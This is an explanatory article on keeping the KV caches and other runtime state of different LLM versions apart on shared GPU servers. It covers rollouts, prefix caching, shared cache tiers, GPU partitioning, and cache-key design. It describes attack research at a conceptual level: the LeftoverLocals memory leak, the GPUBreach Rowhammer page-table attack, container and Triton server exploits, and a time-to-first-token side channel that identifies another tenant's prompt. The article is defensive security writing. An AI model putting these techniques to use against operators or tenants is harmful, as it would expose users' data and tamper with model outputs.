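# Keeping the Runtime State of AI Model Versions Apart on Shared Inference Systems

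## Model versions running side by side and the state they hold

Large language models run on inference systems, which are groups of servers, usually fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), that load a trained model's weights and generate text in reply to requests. The operator often serves several variants of one model at once. For example, it may send a tenth of the traffic to an updated model and the rest to its predecessor, or it may serve many customers who each have a specialised variant of a common base. These variants frequently share hardware, and they may also share data that the servers produce as they work. This shared data can allow one variant to alter another's answers and one customer to learn something about another's requests.

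A *model version* here means a specific combination of a checkpoint (weights saved at some point in training), any adapter applied to it, and the numerical precision at which it runs. Changing any of these creates a different version, even if clients keep using the same model name. *Runtime state* means the data, as distinct from the weights, that a serving system produces while handling requests and keeps for later use.

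### Why several versions run at once

Model versions most commonly run side by side during an update. A server cannot transfer a half-finished answer to another server, and a new server needs time to load its weights, prepare its GPU code and fill its caches. *Rollouts*, the deployment guide for the open-source serving system llm-d, gives these as reasons to replace servers gradually. In a rolling update, the operator replaces perhaps a quarter of the servers at a time. Until the last old server is gone, both versions answer requests behind one address, and users reach either one more or less at random. In a blue-green update, the operator sets up a second complete pool beside the first and moves traffic to it in stages, for instance 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and then all of it. Two full environments cost more, but the operator can go back by changing only the routing weights. This setup also suits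 trial releases, since the router can send beta users to the new pool and everyone else to the old one.

Sometimes an old version keeps running because of the state it holds. The recommendation system in the *TransX Technical Report* (2026) stores histories for all its users, and a full retrain can make those histories unreadable to the new model. The old model and its cache therefore keep serving while a background job builds the new cache.

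Adapters increase the number of versions much further. The usual kind, LoRA, is a small, low-rank set of weight changes that specialises a base model. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) reports that a typical adapter for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up about 400 MB, against 140 GB for the base, so an operator can load the base once and keep many specialised versions beside it. Adapters are also updated themselves. In an example from llm-d's *Adapter Rollout*, 90% of requests to one model name go to the first version of an adapter and 10% to the second, on the same servers.

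Differences in weight precision are easier to overlook. Weights stored in 8 or 4 bits take less memory than 16-bit weights, so a fleet may mix full-precision and compressed replicas of what everyone regards as the same model. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, count weight precision, the adapter and the checkpoint among the properties that can change a server's stored state.

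### One request from arrival to clean-up

Suppose a customer of a travel company types a question into a chat window. The company's application puts its standing instructions before the question and sends both to a model called "assistant". A router receives the text, determines which version the name refers to, and picks a server. The Gateway API Inference Extension, a routing add-on for server clusters, lets an operator map one stable name to a specific version or split its traffic between two versions by percentage.

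The server's inference engine splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and queues the request. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the loop that follows in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. At each step, a scheduler chooses a batch of requests, the GPU runs the model once over the whole batch, and the engine adds the new tokens to the requests that are generating. Requests join and leave the batch between steps. The engine concatenates the batch's sequences into one, and a mask restricts each token's attention to its own request.

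A new request begins with *prefill*, in which the model processes the prompt and computes a key vector and a value vector for every token at every attention layer. Attention lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens by comparing the current token's query vector with their keys and using the result to weight their values. The engine stores the keys and values in the *KV cache* because later tokens will need them again. The next phase, *decode*, generates the output token by token. Each step normally computes a key and value for the latest token only and reads all the others from the cache. Prefill mostly keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decode mostly waits for memory because each step has to load the weights and the caches to produce very little text. For a long prompt, prefill also accounts for much of the *time to first token*, the delay between sending a request and receiving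 the first output token.

Some operators run prefill and decode on different machines, so the KV cache crosses a network in the middle of the request. llm-d requires both machines to run the same version.

vLLM keeps the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default. When the answer is complete, the engine returns the blocks to a pool of free ones, but it does not erase them. With prefix caching on, a full block keeps its contents, and its entry in the lookup table, until the engine needs the space for something else. The traveller's state outlasts the traveller's request, and a later request can pick it up.

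### Why equal text does not mean equal state

Whether a later request may safely do so depends on how the vectors come about. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes the computation at each layer as

k = xW_k and v = xW_v,

where x is the vector that represents the token on entry to the layer, and W_k and W_v are matrices of weights. Take a toy case with x = (1, 2) and a column of W_k that holds 0.5 and 0.25. The corresponding entry of the key is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.0. If further training moves the second weight to 0.30, the same token gets 1.1.

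In deeper layers, an update usually changes both the weights that compute a key and their input, x, which is the output of earlier layers. Through attention, x also carries information from preceding tokens. A cached key therefore depends on the token, its position, the tokens before it and the model's weights. An adapter adds a term to the computation, and compression rounds the weight matrices, so either can change the result for identical text. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a cache from before an update still encodes the context with the old weights.

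Successive checkpoints often have the same number of layers and the same vector lengths, so the new version can load the old one's stored vectors and compute with them without triggering an error. The resulting text may still be fluent, so the mix-up can go unnoticed.

### What a KV cache costs

Operators would have little reason to run this risk if the cache were small. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens,

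where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. Singh gives this figure for Llama-3-70B, and *KV-LTM* (2026) has the same one for the later Llama-3.3-70B. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2.6 GB, and one of 128,000 needs 42 GB. Some 53 conversations of the shorter kind fill as much memory as the model's own 140 GB of weights.

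Newer designs need much less. Some compress keys and values into a shorter vector. Others, such as the Qwen model in *Minima-KV* (2026), use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. The remaining layers keep a fixed-size *recurrent state*, which is a running summary of the text so far.

| Model | KV cache per token | For 8,000 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 327,680 bytes | 2.62 GB | Singh |
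| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 bytes | 0.55 GB | Singh |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 bytes | 0.52 GB, plus recurrent state | *Minima-KV* |
| Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B | 8,064 bytes | 0.06 GB, plus recurrent state | *KV-LTM* |

Memory use still grows with every token, and much of that memory holds duplicate data. If the travel company's standing instructions are 2,000 tokens long, a server running the Llama model for a hundred simultaneous customers would need 65 GB to store a hundred copies of the same vectors. One shared copy takes 0.66 GB, and the server computes it once.

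### Finding a prefix again

A *prefix cache* reuses KV cache entries when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. The match must start at the first token because each token's vectors depend on the tokens before it.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes a lookup by hashes. A hash is a short number that a program computes from some data, and different data almost never give the same one. For each full block the engine computes

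hash(parent block's hash, tokens in this block, extra values),

and the result serves as the *cache key*, the identifier under which the engine stores the block and looks it up. Since each hash contains the one before it, a single different token early in the prompt changes the keys of all later blocks. The extra values can include an adapter's identifier, a hash of an image in the prompt, or a *salt*, a value that limits sharing to requests that carry the same one.

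The engine caches only full blocks, so it recomputes any shared tokens left over in a partial block. In the page's example, with blocks of 4 tokens, a prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one and reuses 8. At the default block length, a 1,000-token instruction text fills 62 blocks, and the engine recomputes the last 8 tokens each time.

SGLang, another open-source engine, uses a radix tree. Each node holds a run of consecutive tokens and the location of their keys and values, and the path from the root to a node represents a prefix. For a new request, SGLang follows the tree down from the root for as long as the tokens match. If two prompts diverge partway through a node, SGLang splits the node there. The travel company's instructions would form a shared path from the root, with a branch for each customer's question.

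Cached state is harder to share in models with recurrent layers. LMSYS, which hosts SGLang's development blog, explains in *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) that full-attention entries stay valid along the whole matched prefix, whereas a recurrent state is valid only at the exact point where the engine saved it. The model also overwrites that state as it processes more tokens, so SGLang first gives each request a private copy to prevent two requests from writing to the same memory.

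vLLM calls prefix caching "almost a free lunch" that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This is a fair description on one condition: everything that affects the keys and values must either be part of the lookup or stay constant throughout the cache.

### Local caches and shared tiers

Inside a single server the condition is fairly easy to meet. The process normally loads one checkpoint at one precision when it starts, and its GPU cache disappears when it stops. Every entry then comes from the same base weights, and the engine has only the adapters to tell apart. (An operator who swaps weights in a running process gives up this protection.)

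A local cache is small and helps only the requests that the router sends to that server. Operators therefore add a *shared cache tier*, which is storage outside any one server process where many servers read and write KV cache entries. It usually consists of ordinary memory and solid-state disks, and *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) puts its size at ten to a hundred times that of local GPU memory.

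SGLang's *HiCache System Design and Optimization* describes a three-level cache. GPU memory (L1) and host memory (L2) are private to one instance of the engine, while L3 storage can serve the whole cluster. The engine first looks for a request's prefix in L1 and L2. If the number of further matching tokens in L3 exceeds a threshold (256 by default), the engine fetches them, computes whatever is still missing, and may write the new entries to L3 for other instances to use. SGLang's *HiCache Best Practices* states that even two instances on the same machine cannot pool their host memory.

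Storing cached state outside GPU memory can greatly increase throughput. LMSYS ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 48 clients over 60 rounds of conversation, each adding 4,096 input tokens. With GPU memory alone, the system processed 9,400 input tokens per second. Adding host memory raised this to 14,300. Adding a 500 GiB external tier raised it to 145,500 and kept the share of prompt tokens that came from the cache near 98%. The workload favoured caching, since every round repeated the entire conversation before it, and the throughput figures include cached tokens that the system did not have to compute. Even so, the tenfold gain from the external tier explains why operators accept the added complexity.

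Shared cache tiers lose the separation that a process boundary provides, because their entries come from many servers and can outlive all of them. After an update, a tier may hold *stale cache*, entries from an earlier model version than the one now reading them. A server can detect stale entries only if their keys record *provenance*, meaning the weights, adapter, precision, storage format and sharing group that produced each entry. Song and colleagues found that shared tiers may identify entries by little more than the tokens and the model's name, although the engine that produced them had the rest of this information.

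### Three kinds of failure

*Contamination* means that state from one deployment or request changes the output of another. For example, suppose a bank replaces its support assistant with a new version, which reuses the cached keys and values that the old version computed for the bank's standing instructions. The new version then gives a customer a different answer about overdraft fees than it would have given with an empty cache, and the log shows no error.

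In a *leak*, one deployment or *tenant* (a customer, team or application whose requests should stay separate) can observe information about another's inputs, even if no output changes. For example, suppose a manager pastes a confidential redundancy letter into an assistant. A journalist with a copy of the letter submits it to the same service, notices that the reply starts sooner than it does for other texts of that length, and concludes that someone has already submitted the letter.

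The remaining failure, *interference*, affects speed and availability. Gordic explains that a very long prompt can monopolise a step of the engine's loop and delay other requests unless the engine splits the prompt into chunks. For example, if someone pastes a 300-page report into one assistant, a student using another on the same server may wait several seconds for her answer to begin, but the answer itself is unchanged.

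A single fault can cause either contamination or an availability problem. If a server loads an entry in a storage format it does not expect, it may misread the numbers and contaminate the answer, or the load may fail.

Each remedy fixes only one of these failures. Giving each tenant its own salt stops the journalist's test from working, but the bank's new assistant still finds the old version's entries because both versions use the bank's salt. Adding the checkpoint to the key protects the bank, but the journalist's test still works whenever she and the manager use the same version. Neither change helps the student, who needs a different scheduling policy or a different server.

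## Choosing where each version runs

Moving the student's assistant to another server would end her wait and stop the two assistants from accessing each other's memory, but it would require a second server. Most operators choose a setup between one machine per version and one process for all versions. Each step towards sharing removes a barrier that the hardware or operating system would otherwise provide.

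The risk from a missing barrier depends on who can run programs on the GPU. The attacks on GPU memory described below require a program on the same GPU. Customers of a GPU cloud can run their own programs, so the attacks threaten it directly. Customers of a text service only send prompts to software the operator controls, so an attacker would first have to break into that software.

### Separate machines and separate GPUs

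Two versions on separate machines share a network, a router and perhaps a cache tier. If one machine crashes or is broken into, the other keeps running. The cache tier is the weak point because a server on its own machine can still fetch a stale entry that another server wrote, so cache keys still have to be correct.

This placement wastes the most capacity when one version has little traffic. Suppose a service needs ten machines with eight GPUs each, and the operator sends 1% of requests to a new version. Those requests amount to a tenth of one machine's work, or 0.8 of one GPU's work. A dedicated machine would be 90% idle, while a dedicated GPU would be 20% idle if the model fits on one. A 70-billion-parameter model with 140 GB of weights needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, which would be 60% idle.

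Versions on different GPUs in one machine have separate GPU memory but share the operating system, the GPU driver, the host's memory and the links between the GPUs. A driver crash can stop both versions. The links can also leak information. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing and other by-products of a computation. One of them, Spy in the GPU Box, leaked the parameters of machine-learning models on multi-GPU systems. Separate virtual machines do not by themselves close such channels, because the versions still share the underlying hardware.

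### Hardware partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven *instances*, each with its own processors and memory. According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, each instance also has separate cache banks, memory controllers and address buses, which give it its own path through the memory system. A long prefill in one instance therefore cannot take the memory bandwidth another instance needs for decode. If the student's assistant had its own instance, someone else's 300-page report would not delay its replies to her.

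NVIDIA (2021) describes the 40 GB A100 GPU as eight 5 GB memory slices and seven compute slices, which an operator can combine only according to a fixed list of profiles. Seven of the smallest instances use 35 GB and leave one memory slice unused. Two 20 GB instances use all the memory but only six of the seven compute slices. Each 20 GB instance could hold a 7-billion-parameter model with about 16 GB of weights, leaving about 4 GB for the KV cache and working data. On the 80 GB card, the same division leaves about 24 GB in each instance.

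Fixed borders are a much bigger drawback than the rounding losses. An instance cannot use spare memory or processors from another instance, and the operator can change the borders only while the affected instances are idle. According to the 2021 edition of NVIDIA's guide, GPUs in MIG mode also could not exchange data directly with one another. That made MIG a poor fit for models that span several GPUs.

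NVIDIA also allows an instance to contain several *compute instances*, which have their own processors but share the parent's memory and copy engines. Operators can overestimate the separation this provides, because two versions in different compute instances still compete for memory bandwidth.

NVIDIA promises that a failure in one MIG instance does not affect applications in the others. This promise covers faults and performance, but not covert signalling. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the GPU's address-translation caches to challenge MIG's isolation guarantees. MIG instances also depend on the same driver and host. For ordinary rollouts, MIG is still the strongest separation available within one chip, if the model fits in an instance.

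### Time-slicing, MPS and elastic memory

When several processes share an unpartitioned GPU, it uses *time-slicing* by default, running one process at a time and switching between them. Each process has its own address space, so it normally cannot access another's data. However, other processes cannot use the processors that one process leaves idle during its turn, and decode leaves many idle because it mostly waits for memory.

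NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run on one GPU at once. The operator can cap each process's share of the processors, but all the processes share the GPU's memory bandwidth, caches and memory capacity. MPS should help most when one version is in prefill while another is in decode, because two versions that are both decoding will compete for bandwidth.

NVIDIA lists memory protection for MPS but no error isolation, so a fault in one process can crash the others. During an update, this may matter more than any attack, because a crash in the new version's GPU code can also crash the old version just when the operator needs to fall back on it.

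Some serving systems move memory from quiet versions to busy ones through an elastic pool, from which several models draw space for their KV caches as traffic changes. Time-slicing and MPS do not do this themselves. The pool uses the GPU well, but a burst of traffic to one version can leave the others short of space. Memory also passes from one model to another while all of them are running, so some component has to make sure that the model receiving it cannot read the old contents.

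An elastic pool may also reveal how busy each version is. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues detected another process's activity by repeatedly querying the driver for the amount of free GPU memory, which requires no special privileges. The amount of free memory follows the traffic if engines return memory when traffic falls, but it hardly changes if every engine reserves a fixed amount at start-up.

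Running adapters in one process removes the last hardware barrier between them, since they share the base weights, the address space and usually the cache. Only the engine's bookkeeping keeps them apart. The engine can put their work into separate queues, which NVIDIA calls streams, but an error in one stream affects the whole process.

| Placement | Still shared | What a fault or attack could cross | Cost in idle capacity |
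|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines | Network, router, any shared cache tier | Stale or wrong entries in the cache tier | Highest: whole machines for each version |
| Separate GPUs in one machine | Also the host, driver and links between GPUs | Driver crashes, break-ins on the host, side channels | High: whole GPUs for each version |
| MIG instances | Also the physical chip | Break-ins on the host, covert signals within the chip | Medium: fixed slices that cannot lend capacity |
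| Time-slicing | Also all GPU processors, in turn, and memory capacity | Leftover data on some GPUs, attacks on GPU memory, delays | Medium: processors unused during a turn stay idle |
| MPS | The same resources, at the same time | The same, and an error in one process can stop the others | Low |
| Elastic memory pool | Also the memory that holds KV caches | Uncleared memory, shortage of space, visible traffic levels | Low |
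| Adapters in one process | Everything except the adapter weights | Any crash or bookkeeping error in the engine | Lowest |

### Data left behind on the GPU

A process boundary protects data only if the GPU clears its memory before the next program can read it. *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination could fail to clear *local memory*. GPU programs use this fast region as scratch space, in particular for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. On affected chips, one program's values remained there when the next program started. An attacker could run a program that read local memory without first writing to it, and copy out the values left there.

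In the demonstration, one user chatted with a language model while another user on the same GPU listened in from a different process or container. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of the listening program recovered about 5.5 MB. Over one query to a 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered about 181 MB in total, and the attacker could closely reconstruct the model's answer. The attack read the intermediate results of a computation in progress, so turning off the prefix cache would not have prevented it.

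CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, noted that the testers did not observe the problem on NVIDIA devices. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* (2024) reported that Imagination had updated its drivers and firmware, while Qualcomm had patched some devices without publishing a complete list. Apple's iPhone 15 models did not appear vulnerable, but its M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable on 16 January 2024.

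AMD's fix is the most relevant to servers. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that prevents processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it. AMD expects a slowdown that depends on how many processes would otherwise have run at the same time. An operator who puts several versions on one AMD GPU to use it more fully therefore loses some of that benefit by enabling the mode.

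AMD began releasing the fix in May 2024 but took more than a year to cover the whole range. For the MI300X, a data-centre chip, a host driver update that month separated virtual machines from each other, but separating processes within one machine requires version 6.2.4 of AMD's ROCm software. AMD dates the corresponding firmware for the MI210 to June 2025. In July 2025 it was still aiming to release the fix for some Radeon cards in October. An audit of such a server should check both the driver version and whether the administrator has turned the mode on.

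### Who clears memory, and when

LeftoverLocals concerned scratch memory on the chip, which only the vendor's driver and firmware can reliably clear between programs. Model weights and KV caches sit in the GPU's much larger main memory. On the one NVIDIA card they tested, Lin and colleagues observed that the runtime software zeroed regions of this memory after a program freed them. An operator who depends on this behaviour should test it on its own hardware and driver.

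The GPU driver does not clear memory between requests. An inference engine typically reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts and manages it as a private pool. vLLM frees blocks after each request without erasing them, and because the blocks stay in the pool, the driver does not erase them either.

The engine is therefore responsible for keeping requests apart within a process. If its bookkeeping is correct, a request reads only blocks that it filled or matched in the prefix cache. If the engine mistakenly assigns it another request's block, no hardware check prevents the read, because both requests belong to the same process and may read all of its memory.

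When an operator hands a GPU from one tenant to another, unloading the first tenant's model may leave the engine's memory pool, and the old cache in it, intact. Ending the process releases the memory to the driver, which can then clear it. Copies in external cache storage remain after the process ends, so the operator has to delete them separately.

### GPUBreach

Clearing freed memory does not protect data that a process is still using. The address space is supposed to protect that data, but Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto got around it using *Rowhammer*, a weakness of memory chips that store each bit as a small electrical charge. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can drain charge from a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, even though the program has no permission to write to that row.

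The attackers targeted the *page table*, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each process has its own, and NVIDIA GPUs store the tables in the same memory as ordinary data. The attackers first got one of their own page tables stored at a location where they knew a bit would flip. They then flipped the bit, which made one entry point to a different location, and got the driver to place another of their page tables there. They could then edit that second table to reach any part of the GPU's memory.

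The test card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also offer, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attackers needed only ordinary permission to run programs on it. In six memory banks they found 34 bits they could flip, nine of which suited the attack, and the search took about three hours per usable bit. The attack itself took 17 seconds on average and worked under both time-slicing and MPS.

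The attack gave full read and write access to other processes' GPU memory. In 1,000 runs of another program's key exchange, the attackers recovered the secret key 44 times, although it stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. A language model's weights stay there for as long as the server runs. Lin and colleagues copied about 16 GB of weights in about a minute and a half and used statistics of each layer to identify the model's family. Fine-tuned variants closely matched their base models, so the method could not identify the specific version. The experiments did not include a KV cache, but the same access would cover it because it is also in GPU memory.

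Write access is a more direct threat to a version's output. Lin and colleagues changed one branch instruction in the GPU-memory copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The classifiers did not crash, and their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the attack, because they were intact. A cache key would not have helped either, because the attack changed the code that computes every answer.

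The attackers also went from the GPU to the host and gained root access, which is full control of the machine. The usual defence is the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It was on but did not stop the attack, because the GPU could still write to buffers that the NVIDIA driver had set aside for it, and the driver used some of the values in them without checking. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted.

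Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped ones, did better, because the demonstrated attack works only when ECC is off. Turning it on uses 6.25% of the memory and slows such cards by up to 10%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. The researchers do not regard ECC as a complete defence, since attacks on ordinary computer memory have flipped enough bits at once to get past it. Disabling unified memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the GPU and the host, also blocks the attack as published, but it limits what applications can do. The paper lists the effects of MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

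Large models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it is not known whether the result carries over to them. Lin and colleagues did not attack HBM and knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on the server GPUs that use it. Whether bits can be flipped depends on the memory technology, its manufacturer and the defences inside the chip, such as the error correction in HBM3. Even on two other NVIDIA GPUs, a laptop RTX 3080 and a server L4, the researchers observed no flips and had to simulate them to test the later steps of the attack.

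Caution is still warranted because the page-table technique applies to any NVIDIA GPU on which an attacker can flip suitable bits. A July 2025 NVIDIA security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the GPU generations that Rowhammer may affect. The step from GPU to host relies on driver flaws and does not depend on the GPU model. The Hacker News (2026) reported GPUBreach together with two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge.

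For GDDR6 cards, there is enough evidence to justify turning on ECC and keeping strangers' programs off any GPU that serves the operator's models. For HBM cards, the evidence supports keeping ECC on and watching for new results, but it does not show that programs sharing a GPU can read each other's memory.

### Flaws in containers and model servers

The software around the GPU has been easier to attack than the GPU's memory. Operators often run each version in a *container*, which packages a program with its libraries and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Containers on the same machine share an operating-system kernel, and on NVIDIA systems a program called the Container Toolkit gives them access to the GPUs.

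*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit runs small programs called hooks while it prepares a container. A malicious container could exploit the way the toolkit handled these hooks to gain root access to the host, and Wiz did this with a three-line container recipe. An attacker with root access also controls the settings for MIG, so hardware partitions then offer little protection.

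The danger is greatest where customers supply the containers. SecurityWeek singled out managed AI services on shared GPUs, where one customer could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine. An operator that runs only containers it built itself is much less exposed, although a compromised third-party image would create the same risk.

According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, but it affects versions before 1.17.5 only when they run in CDI mode, an alternative way of giving containers access to devices. NVIDIA had disclosed another toolkit flaw, CVE-2025-23359, in February 2025, and states in its entry at GCVE (2025) that this flaw did not affect systems using CDI. An operator who switched an old version to CDI mode to avoid the February flaw would therefore have exposed it to the July one. Upgrading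 past 1.17.7 avoids this problem. The February fix also changed which CUDA libraries the toolkit loads by default, so operators should test their containers after upgrading.

Triton, NVIDIA's open-source model server, had flaws that an attacker could reach without supplying a container. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), using a record NVIDIA submitted, describes a flaw in all versions before 25.07 that let a request to Triton's Python component make the server write outside the memory meant for it. Wiz found that an attacker could combine this flaw with two others to take over the server. An alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists further Triton flaws from August 2025, including one with a severity score of 9.8 that let a crafted web request overflow the server's memory.

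Triton can run many models at once and route each request to the right one. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* quotes Wiz's warning that a takeover could expose data and let the attacker steal models and alter their responses. If two versions run in one Triton server, someone with access to either could use a takeover to reach both. Separate server processes would confine the first break-in to one version, unless the attacker also escapes to the host. A takeover can also let an outsider run a program on the GPU, which GPUBreach requires.

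Operators that have installed the fixes for these flaws are safe from these particular attacks. But three critical disclosures in seven months suggest that tenants who do not trust each other need more than a container between them. If each tenant has a virtual machine with its own GPU, or at least its own MIG instance, an attacker must first break out of a separate operating system to reach another tenant.

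### What confidential computing protects

All the placements so far leave the host's owner in control, and someone with root access to the host can normally inspect the memory of programs running there. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine whose memory the host cannot read, and the connection to the GPU is encrypted. Before sending any data, the customer can request signed evidence from the hardware of which software and firmware it has started.

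NVIDIA offers this protection on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. According to NVIDIA's product page, operators can combine it with MIG to give up to seven customers their own protected instances of one GPU. This would suit a hospital that wants to run a model in a public cloud without giving the cloud's administrators access to patient records.

The protection is incomplete even against the host. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that information about the messages between the processor and the GPU can leak in confidential-computing settings. An attacker may learn something from the pattern of messages without reading their contents.

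Confidential computing also isolates a whole virtual machine from the outside but adds no separation within it. If a bank runs the old and new versions of its support assistant in one protected process, the cloud provider cannot read the customers' questions, but the new version can still load the keys and values that the old one computed for the bank's instructions. The signed evidence would not reveal this mistake, because the hardware can confirm which software started but not whether that software looks up the right cache entry.

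## Building cache keys that tell versions apart

The cache key determines whether the bank's new assistant loads the old one's keys and values. If both versions derive the same cache key for the same text, the new one loads any entries the old one stored. Otherwise, it finds no match and computes its own. Song and colleagues tested this step on twelve models and more than 160 configurations of vLLM and SGLang, and describe their preprint as the first systematic study of the problem.

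### What the shared key leaves out

Within one server, vLLM's block hashes differ by adapter and salt, and the checkpoint and precision rarely change. In a shared tier, separate software called a *connector* builds the key. When the engine does not find a prefix locally, it passes the tokens to the connector, which derives a key and queries the external store.

Song and colleagues read the source code of three independently written connectors for vLLM: LMCache's, vLLM's own filesystem store, and the integration with the Mooncake store. Each receives the token numbers, the model's name, the number of GPUs the model spans, the current GPU's position among them, and the data type of the KV cache. The engine also has the adapter, the salt, the checkpoint, and the precision of the weights, but it passes none of these to the connectors. LMCache accepts an optional tag, though not through the engine's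 normal request record.

Three separate teams made the same omission because these stores all rest on the idea that equal text should produce equal keys, so that any server can reuse any other's work. One deployment guide tells operators to change the store's namespace whenever they change weights, compression or adapters, which would be unnecessary if the key included them. The researchers also cite a 2026 request for adapter-aware keys in LMCache that was "closed as not planned".

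LMCache is a common choice for shared KV cache storage. vLLM's *Sharing KV Cache Across Instances*, a guide to its production stack, uses LMCache for this purpose, and AWS's *Setting up tiered KV cache* describes a managed cluster-wide cache that also uses it. Operators of such systems have to check themselves whether their deployment adds the missing fields.

SGLang 0.5.20 separates requests by salt and by a handle for each adapter, but not by checkpoint or weight precision. The earlier 0.5.8.post1 did not separate them by salt either.

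### One collision, step by step

Suppose the bank's standing instructions are 512 tokens long and its assistant runs on two GPUs. A customer's question reaches a server with the old version. Neither the local cache nor the shared tier holds the instructions, so the server computes their keys and values. On the first GPU, the connector hashes the tokens and stores the result under a key such as

support-assistant · GPU 0 of 2 · bfloat16 · 9f3a,

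where bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format and 9f3a stands for the hash of the tokens.

The operator now starts a server with the new checkpoint under the same model name. The server's local cache is empty, but the next customer's request begins with the same 512 tokens, so the connector derives the same key and finds the entry. The server loads the old version's vectors and skips prefill for the instructions. It then processes the customer's question with the new weights, but every token of the question and the answer attends to keys and values from the old weights, a combination nobody tested.

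The damage can also spread, because in the deeper layers the vectors for the customer's question depend on the stale vectors before them. If the new server writes the question's vectors to the tier, the tier will hold entries that neither version would have produced alone. Deleting everything the old servers wrote would not remove these entries, because a new server wrote them.

### How the researchers measured the harm

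In each test, one server process, the *seeder*, filled the store under one configuration, and a separate process, the *retriever*, then requested the same tokens under another. Song and colleagues compared the retriever's answers with those of an *isolated reference*, which had the same configuration as the retriever but no shared tier. They also had the retriever read entries it had written itself, to check whether loading from the store changed answers even when the entries were right. A counter in the engine recorded how many tokens came from the store.

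To measure correctness, the researchers trained pairs of models or adapters to classify reviews by opposite rules, so that one labels a favourable review positive and the other labels it negative. Each counts as correct when it follows its own rule. This design makes it easy to detect when one is influenced by the other's state, but it probably exaggerates the usual harm because real versions rarely disagree this completely.

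| What differed | Test | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the other's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 short reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Checkpoint, 0.5B parameters | 300 reviews | 0.893 | 0.750 |
| Checkpoint, 7B | 300 reviews | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Checkpoint, 14B | 300 reviews | 0.957 | 0.910 |
| Checkpoint, 32B | 300 reviews | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| Weight precision, 7B | 200 reviews | 0.970 | 0.970 |
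| KV number format | Reasoning problems | 0.94 | 0 |

With adapters, 32 answers changed from right to wrong and two changed from wrong to right. On 200 longer film reviews, accuracy fell from 0.945 to 0.715. There are only two labels and the adapters follow opposite rules, so a wrong answer under one adapter is the answer the other would give. If the adapters belong to different customers, one customer receives the other's result.

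The loss between checkpoints shrank from 14.3 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.4 points at 32 billion, which is small enough to be chance. About 92% of prompts loaded foreign state at every model size, so the larger models were just as exposed. On SGLang, the loss also fell, from 3.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.5 points at 7 billion, which could also be chance. These results do not show that large models are safe, because 300 reviews are too few to distinguish a small loss at 32 billion from no loss.

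Mixing weight precisions had a milder effect. The researchers let a server with 16-bit weights and one with 8-bit weights share a store, and all 40 test prompts collided. Of the answers, 34 changed, some in wording and some in the facts stated. But accuracy in the graded tests did not fall significantly, and all 60 answers in a test of extracting facts from memos still matched the clean reference.

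A mismatch in the KV cache's own number format did far more damage, because the retriever misread the stored values. On SGLang, accuracy on reviews fell to about 0.47, roughly chance, and models of every size failed all the reasoning problems. In one variant, the mismatched entry never finished loading under SGLang's default policy, so the request hung. LMCache already includes the data type in its key, which prevents this collision on vLLM.

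Leaving the salt out of the shared store's keys doesn't change any answers, but it lets information about prompts leak between servers. In this test, the victim's request carried a salt, and the attacker used a different server. The attacker submitted a list of candidate prompts, measured the time to first token for each, and picked the one whose timing suggested it was already in the shared store. With up to ten candidates, the attacker always identified the victim's prompt. With 100, the success rate was 93%, against 1% for a blind guess. Heavy load on the store hid the timing difference. The attack can only identify prompts on the list, but the journalist with a copy of the redundancy letter needs only one candidate. A salt would stop her on the manager's own server, but the shared store would undo that protection.

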